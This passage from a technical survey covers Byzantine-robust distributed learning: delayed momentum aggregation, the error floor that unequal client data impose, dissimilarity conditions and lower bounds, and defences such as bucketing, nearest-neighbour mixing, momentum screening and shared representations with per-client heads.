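1. The server moves the model from x to x′ = x − ηg and samples a small group of clients.
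2. Each honest client estimates how much its gradient changed between x and x′, compresses the result and shortens it if it is longer than a limit λ.
3. The server applies the same limit to every message, combines the messages with a robust rule and adds the result to g.

The limit λ is proportional to the distance the model has just moved, ‖x′ − x‖. When the loss is smooth, an honest gradient can change only in proportion to that distance, so a suitable limit removes little information from honest workers. Even if attackers fill the whole sample, they can change g by at most a fixed multiple of λ, so they can do less damage as the steps become smaller.

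At random intervals, the server contacts a larger group and replaces g with a robust combination of exact gradients. The server does not clip these gradients, so the larger group needs an honest majority. The rounds in between can have as few as one participant.

The method converges for smooth non-convex losses, and with full participation its bounds match those of Byz-VR-MARINA. The server stores no records of individual clients, so it does not have to recognise a client from one round to the next. Its drawback, as with Byz-VR-MARINA, is the computation needed for exact gradients. Malinovsky and colleagues also suggest a simpler version that adds clipping to any robust method, including worker momentum, but they offer it as a heuristic without a proof.

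### Storing messages from absent clients

Delayed momentum aggregation, first released in 2025, prevents Byzantine clients from gaining a majority by chance when only some clients take part in a round. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) have the server store each client's latest momentum vector. In every round, the robust rule receives n vectors, with new ones from the clients that took part and stored ones from the rest. If 20 per cent of all clients are Byzantine, 20 per cent of the vectors come from Byzantine clients, whoever took part in that round.

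Their algorithm, DeMoA, samples each client with probability p. The vector mᵢ of an honest client changes as follows:

- If client i takes part: mᵢ ← (1 − αp)mᵢ + αgᵢ
- If it is absent: mᵢ ← (1 − αp)mᵢ

On average over the sampling, this equals ordinary momentum with weight αp on the new gradient. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the momentum averages over about 100 rounds, in which a client takes part about ten times. A client's stored vector shrinks by 1 per cent each round the client is absent. Leaving the vector unchanged until the client returned would give the same result on average but add variance, because it would then shrink in large steps at random times.

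When clients have similar data, DeMoA's error shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The error's leading terms are proportional to 1/√(pT), where p is the participation rate, so reducing participation from 100 to 10 per cent requires about ten times as many rounds for the same error. Each client takes part in a tenth of those rounds, so it computes about the same number of gradients in total.

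The theorem also limits the share of Byzantine clients. If B = 0, meaning that differences between clients' gradients do not grow with the gradient itself, the condition is

δ < 1 / (60 · c · α · (1 − p))

as well as δ < 1/2, where c is the constant in the robust rule's error bound. With c = 10, α = 1 and very low participation, fewer than one client in 600 may be Byzantine. Otsuka and colleagues call this mild because the limit does not shrink to zero as participation falls, but it is very strict for a real system. A smaller α relaxes it. At α = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the limit is about one in 54. In noisy training, the theorem makes α smaller as the run gets longer, so the condition eventually allows any minority.

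The experiments used far more attackers than the strict form of the condition allows. Otsuka and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and 10 per cent participation. They combined several training methods with centered clipping and tested five attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation. Methods that used only the current participants' vectors, with or without momentum, collapsed in the first epoch. DeMoA trained stably and reached the highest accuracy in most settings.

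The heuristic version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP stayed stable when the workers' data were similar but was less accurate. When their data differed, its results varied widely and it sometimes failed. The comparison gives little evidence about the version with a convergence proof, which the researchers did not test.

At 50 per cent participation on MNIST, the methods without stored vectors collapsed by the fourth epoch, after about 120 rounds. The probability of a Byzantine majority in that time is only about 5 per cent, so either the draw of workers was unlucky or the rules failed before Byzantine workers had a majority. DeMoA also performed poorly with some of the other robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to combinations of participation and Byzantine share that the rules could not tolerate.

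DeMoA also did better than ordinary momentum in a test with 20 clients, 50 per cent participation and no attackers. The stored vectors help because they let every update include information from all clients, not just those present.

Storage is a practical obstacle. With a million clients and a model of ten million parameters, the stored vectors would take up 40 terabytes at four bytes per number. Otsuka and colleagues suggest compressing them but leave the details to future work.

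DeMoA solves the problem of changing participation by relying even more on fixed identities. The server must match each returning client to its stored vector, and a client that rejoins under a new name leaves behind an old vector that still counts in the aggregation while it fades. Low participation also lengthens the memory from about 1/α rounds to 1/(αp), so false gradients affect training for longer after a client becomes honest again. The timed switches that defeat worker momentum would probably work against DeMoA too, with longer gaps between them. Otsuka and colleagues did not test changing identities, and they leave attacks designed for the stored vectors to future research.

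## Unequal data and the error that memory cannot remove, 2020–2026

Most guarantees for defences with memory assume that honest workers draw from the same data. Their gradients then differ only because of noise, which fades when each worker averages its gradients over time. In federated learning, one phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly scanned receipts, so their gradients would differ even if both phones computed them exactly.

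An honest worker's gradient then has three parts:

gᵢ = ∇f(x) + dᵢ + noise

Here f is the average loss of the honest workers, and dᵢ is the lasting difference between worker i's exact gradient and ∇f(x). Worker momentum shrinks the noise but not dᵢ. Suppose dᵢ typically has length σ. Without momentum, the honest vectors have a spread of 2σ². Momentum with β = 0.99 reduces this to about 1.005σ², and further averaging cannot bring it below σ².

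An honest worker with unusual data therefore deviates in the same direction every round, as a patient attacker does. A running total that catches an attacker with a constant shift of 0.3σ after about 280 rounds would catch this worker equally fast.

Larger mini-batches have the same limitation. In *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, Data and Diggavi (2020) gave an early analysis of mini-batch training on unequal data. The terms in their error bound that come from noise shrink as the batch grows, but the term that comes from differences between workers remains.

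### Failures with and without attackers

When honest workers send +1 or −1 at random, the median's errors cancel over many rounds. If each worker's value is instead fixed by its data, the error is the same in every round. For example, with thirteen workers at +1 and twelve at −1, the true mean is 0.04, but the median is always +1.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found this effect in training. They divided an unbalanced version of MNIST among 20 honest workers. When every worker had a similar mix of digits, all the rules they tested reached at least 97.7 per cent accuracy. When the workers held different digits, the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4 per cent, while plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent.

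They also designed an attack for unequal data, called mimic, in which every Byzantine worker copies the same honest worker. The copied vectors are genuine, so no test of a single vector can reject them, but they give one worker's data too much weight. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 and balanced classes, Krum's accuracy under this attack was 37.3 per cent when the workers' data differed and 90.4 per cent when their data were similar. A server could look for exact duplicates, but attackers with data similar to the copied worker's could avoid this check by drawing their own mini-batches.

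### (G, B)-dissimilarity

To prove anything about unequal data, researchers have to limit how much honest workers may differ. The standard condition, (G, B)-dissimilarity, requires that for all parameters x,

average of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

G limits how much the honest workers' gradients can differ where their average is zero, and B limits how much further they can differ as the average gradient grows.

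Earlier work mostly used G alone. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this condition excludes even simple regression. In its example, one worker's gradient is x and the other's is always 0. The average is x/2 and the spread is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough. The example satisfies the condition that uses both constants, with G = 0 and B = 1.

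G can also be zero for a very large neural network that can fit every honest worker's data at once, because all the honest workers' gradients then vanish at the same point. Contradictory labels would prevent this, for instance if two honest workers labelled the same picture differently.

### The error floor with and without momentum

Ruan and colleagues bound the error of distributed SGD under this condition for any κ-robust rule, meaning a rule whose squared error is at most κ times the honest spread. As the number of rounds grows, their bounds on E‖∇f(x)‖² approach these floors, leaving out constants:

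- Without momentum: κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)
- With worker momentum: κG²/(1 − κB²)

Momentum removes σ² from the floor but leaves G² and B². (One summary formula in the paper swaps G and B, but the corollary it refers to has them in the right places.)

If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, the server's rule has the lowest possible κ, 1/3, and B² is 1, then the factor κ/(1 − κB²) is 0.5.

| Setting | σ² | G² | Floor without momentum | Floor with momentum |
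|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches, similar data | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Small batches, unequal data | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Batches 64 times larger, unequal data | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.125 |

Momentum lowers the floor about a hundredfold in the first row, fivefold in the second and hardly at all in the third.

The floor also rises steeply with B. Raising B² from 1 to 2 doubles every figure in the table, and at B² = 3 the denominator reaches zero, so the guarantee no longer holds.

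The constants matter more for momentum. The formal theorem requires κB² to be below 1/56, which the example does not satisfy. Even when B = 0, the floor with momentum is 56κG², whereas the floor without it approaches κ(σ² + G²) when the learning rate is small. The printed bounds therefore guarantee a lower floor with momentum only if σ² is more than 55 times G². Ruan and colleagues note that other parameter choices would relax the limit on κB² to 1/28.

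### Why no algorithm can remove the floor

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in the bucketing paper that unequal data impose a minimum error of order δG² on every algorithm, however many gradients the workers compute. Allouah and colleagues extended the result to differences between workers that grow with the gradient. A simplified version of their construction shows why keeping a record of each worker does not help.

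Suppose 25 workers train a model with one parameter. Workers 1 to 5 have the loss (x − z)²/2, with its minimum at z, and the other twenty have the loss x²/2, with its minimum at 0. Every worker sends the exact gradient of its loss in every round. Now consider two cases:

1. Workers 21 to 25 are Byzantine. The honest group consists of five workers with a minimum at z and fifteen with a minimum at 0, so its average loss has a minimum at z/4.
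2. Workers 1 to 5 are Byzantine. All the honest workers have their minimum at 0.

The server receives the same messages from the same workers in both cases. In the impossibility proof for memoryless rules, a server could identify the Byzantine workers by tallying messages, because they sent rare gradients far more often than honest workers would. Here the tallies are the same in both cases, so the server cannot use them to tell which workers are Byzantine. Its safest answer is z/8, halfway between the two minima. G² is 3z²/16 in the first case, and the squared gradient at z/8 is z²/64, or G²/12.

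The general lower bound for a non-convex loss is

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ ¼ · b/(n − (2 + B²)b) · G²

With B = 0, the bound is G²/12 for this example. It becomes infinite when δ = 1/(2 + B²), and Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any accuracy at or above that fraction. The limit is a half when B = 0, a third when B² = 1 and a fifth when B² = 3.

An example with flat losses shows why the lower limit holds. Suppose five workers have their minimum at z, five have theirs at 0, and fifteen have a constant loss, so they always send a gradient of zero. If the fifteen and one group of five are honest, the honest minimum is that group's minimum. The fifteen provide no information about which group is honest, so the server cannot tell whether the honest minimum is z or 0, and z can be arbitrarily large. In this example, B² is 3 and exactly a fifth of the workers are Byzantine.

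When the workers send exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues prove that a κ-robust rule reaches an error floor of κG²/(1 − κB²). If κ has its lowest possible value, b/(n − 2b), this floor is only four times the lower bound. Training also slows down by a factor of 1 − κB², and whether any method can avoid this slowdown is an open question.

An experiment tested the limit by training a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding a single digit class, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This would match the theoretical limit if B² were 2. But the rules had a higher κ than the best possible rule, so they may have failed at a smaller Byzantine fraction than the limit for all algorithms.

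Two later lower bounds concern κ-robust rules specifically.

| Source | Order of the floor on the squared gradient | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues | δG² | every algorithm, B = 0 |
| Allouah and colleagues | bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b) | every algorithm |
| Shi and colleagues | κG² | a broad class of gradient methods, including momentum, with the worst κ-robust rule, B = 0 |
| Ruan and colleagues | κG²/(1 − κB²) | distributed SGD with or without worker momentum, with the worst κ-robust rule |

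Shi and colleagues describe the first bound as applying to rules that ignore workers' identities. The two cases above show that knowing the identities would not remove the error floor.

Ruan and colleagues prove their bound by adapting their proof for noise, which uses two honest workers and a worst-case rule. In that proof, the workers' deviations from the average change sign at random, so momentum would shrink them. With unequal data, the deviations keep the same sign, so the proof also holds with momentum. As with noise, the result limits only what anyone can prove from κ alone.

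### Experiments with 17 workers

Ruan and colleagues also ran their MNIST test of noise with larger batches, unequal data and attackers. They used Krum or MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and both medians, with β = 0 or 0.9. For comparison, they averaged the honest workers' momentum without a robust rule. They reported the results as training curves.

| Batch size | Workers' data | Byzantine workers | Result |
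|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | very different | 0 | momentum made almost no difference, and both versions fell short of plain averaging |
| 1 | similar | 0 | momentum nearly closed a large gap |
| 1 | very different | 0 | momentum helped, but a gap remained |
| 1 | very different | 4 | momentum helped under all three attacks, but a gap remained |

The attacks were relabelled images, reversed gradients and a strengthened version of *A Little Is Enough*, in which the attackers tried six shifts of between half and two standard deviations each round and used the most damaging one. The same pattern appeared when Ruan and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with batches of four images and moderately unequal data.

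The first two rows agree well with the formulas. The gaps in the last two rows are harder to interpret, because momentum with β = 0.9 still leaves about 5 per cent of the noise variance, and the noise is very large with one image per batch. Part of the gap that Ruan and colleagues attribute to unequal data could be leftover noise.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Averaging over time cannot remove the differences between workers with unequal data, but a server can average across workers before it applies a robust rule. The two main methods for doing this work within a single round and can be combined with worker momentum.

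The bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues randomly divides the workers into buckets of s in every round, averages the vectors in each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. This divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s. But one Byzantine worker spoils its bucket's average, so the Byzantine share can become s times larger. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine, buckets of two leave up to 5 of 13 averages spoiled, and buckets of three could leave a majority spoiled, 5 of 9.

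The next table shows accuracy (%) on MNIST with unequal data, before and after adding buckets of two. The first two result columns are for unbalanced classes without attackers, and the last two are for the mimic attack.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
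| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centered clipping needed little help, probably because it shortens unusual vectors instead of discarding them. When data were unequal, momentum alone was not enough against the two 2019 attacks, and adding bucketing improved the results.

Bucketing's guarantee holds only on average over the random groups. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that an unlucky grouping can leave the server highly vulnerable to Byzantine workers. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, averages each vector with its closest neighbours. It involves no random choice, and its guarantee holds for any Byzantine minority.

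In the seven-worker example, the honest values are 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.35, and both Byzantine workers send 0.6. Mixing replaces each value with the average of the five values nearest to it, including itself. The three copies of 0.6 become 0.74, the 0.9 becomes 0.85, and the other three values become 1.0, the honest average. Krum now returns 0.74 instead of 0.6, so its error falls from 0.4 to 0.26. However, the median moves from 0.9 to 0.85, so its error rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

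Mixing therefore improves the worst case, bringing κ down to the order of b/n for rules such as Krum and the medians, but it does not improve every result. The proven benefit is greatest when there are few attackers. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the bound for Krum with mixing is 18.7, worse than the 7.8 that Bareilles and colleagues proved without it. Mixing also requires computing the distance between every pair of vectors, as Krum does.

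Neither method lowers G, so neither removes the floor. They bring the floor closer to the limit for all algorithms.

### Momentum screening

Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, limit the largest difference (here called G_max) between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average as their measure of inequality, instead of the average squared difference, G².

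Their method, momentum screening, works as follows:

1. Each honest worker sends its momentum.
2. The server keeps a vector only if at least half of all the vectors lie within a distance τ of it.
3. The server averages the vectors it has kept. Every worker gets a new chance in the next round.

If τ is at least the largest distance between two honest vectors, every honest worker passes. A Byzantine vector that passes must lie within τ of some honest vector, and therefore within 2τ of the honest average. The final average is then off by at most 2δτ, so its squared error is at most 4δ²τ². Momentum removes most of the noise that would otherwise require a larger τ, leaving τ of the order of G_max.

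Screening has an error floor of order δ²G_max², compared with δG² for bucketing and centered clipping. Murata and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order when G_max is the only limit on the workers' differences. Ignoring constant factors, screening has the lower floor when δ is below (G/G_max)². If G_max is twice G and 1 of 25 workers is Byzantine, the two floors are 0.0064G² and 0.04G². With 5 Byzantine workers they are 0.16G² and 0.2G², a much smaller relative advantage for screening.

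One honest worker with unusual data can reverse the comparison. Suppose 19 honest workers have identical data and a twentieth has very different data. G_max² is then 19 times G², and screening has the lower floor only if fewer than about 5 per cent of workers are Byzantine. Murata and colleagues measured G_max at roughly one to three times G in several neural networks.

The method was tested with 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine. Half of each honest worker's data was a random sample and the other half came from only a few classes. All methods used momentum with β = 0.9, and Krum and the medians also used bucketing. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the most damaging of five attacks.

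| Rule | MNIST, small network | MNIST, VGG11 | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.3 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.2 | 67.0 | 27.4 | 19.1 |
| Krum | 92.8 | 98.7 | 33.7 | 40.6 |
| Geometric median | 90.2 | 72.8 | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Centered clipping | 93.2 | 95.3 | 35.4 | 22.7 |
| Momentum screening | 94.5 | 99.0 | 44.6 | 82.8 |

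*A Little Is Enough* was the most damaging attack for most rules. The large lead on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, a deep image classifier, may be partly due to tuning, because Murata and colleagues chose τ separately for each model and dataset but set the clipping radius by a general formula from the bucketing paper. None of the attacks placed vectors just inside the screening distance, where they would do the most harm without being removed.

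The server can screen without knowing b, but it needs a suitable τ, and choosing τ requires some idea of how much honest workers differ.

### Would a longer record help?

A longer record shows more precisely how a worker differs from the others, but not whether the cause is different data or Byzantine behaviour. In the example with 25 workers, the Byzantine workers act consistently with a fixed loss, just as the honest ones do. Even after a million rounds, the server could identify exactly which workers favour z but could not determine whether to count them.

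A record of a worker's gradients could at best show whether they are consistent with one fixed dataset. This might expose attackers who adjust their vectors to everyone else's in each round, but not a worker that computes correct gradients on poisoned data. Excluding every worker that looks unusual would not solve the problem either, because, as Karimireddy and colleagues point out, an honest outlier may be a valuable source of specialised data.

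Time does help when G = 0. The honest workers' gradients then become more alike as training progresses, so a persistent attacker stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the error shrinks to zero in this case if

B² < 1/(60cδ)

where c is the constant in the rule's error bound. They expect sufficiently large models to meet the requirement that G = 0 in most realistic settings. The limit on B is much stricter, however. With c = 1 and 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, B² must be below 0.083, whereas the impossibility result rules out success only from B² = 3.

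### Sharing only part of the model

The floor exists because all honest workers must share a single model. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, drop that requirement. The workers jointly train a representation, the part of the model that turns raw data into features, but each has its own head, a final layer that turns those features into predictions.

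In each round, a worker first fits its head to its own data. It then computes a gradient for the shared representation, adds this gradient to its momentum and sends the updated momentum to the server. The server combines the workers' momentum vectors with a κ-robust rule and never receives the heads.

If one representation suits every honest worker, the heads can account for their remaining differences. As the representation improves, the honest gradients for the shared part become more alike, so attackers have less variation to hide in. In the example with 25 workers, each worker could keep its own minimum, 0 or z, and the server would not have to choose between them.

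Toso and colleagues prove a bound with no lasting term for differences between workers' models. Apart from terms that fade as 1/√T, what remains is of order

κσ_y² · ( d_rep/(N(n − b)) + d_head/N )

where σ_y² is the noise in the labels, N is the number of examples each worker uses per round, and d_rep and d_head are the numbers of parameters in the representation and in one head. This error does not shrink with more rounds, but ten times as many examples per round make it ten times smaller.

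The result does not contradict the lower bounds, because the workers end up with different models. It depends on a single representation being able to serve all honest workers, and the proof also assumes that every worker fits its head exactly in each round. If two groups of honest workers need different features, their gradients for the shared representation will continue to differ, and Byzantine workers can again use that difference to hide.
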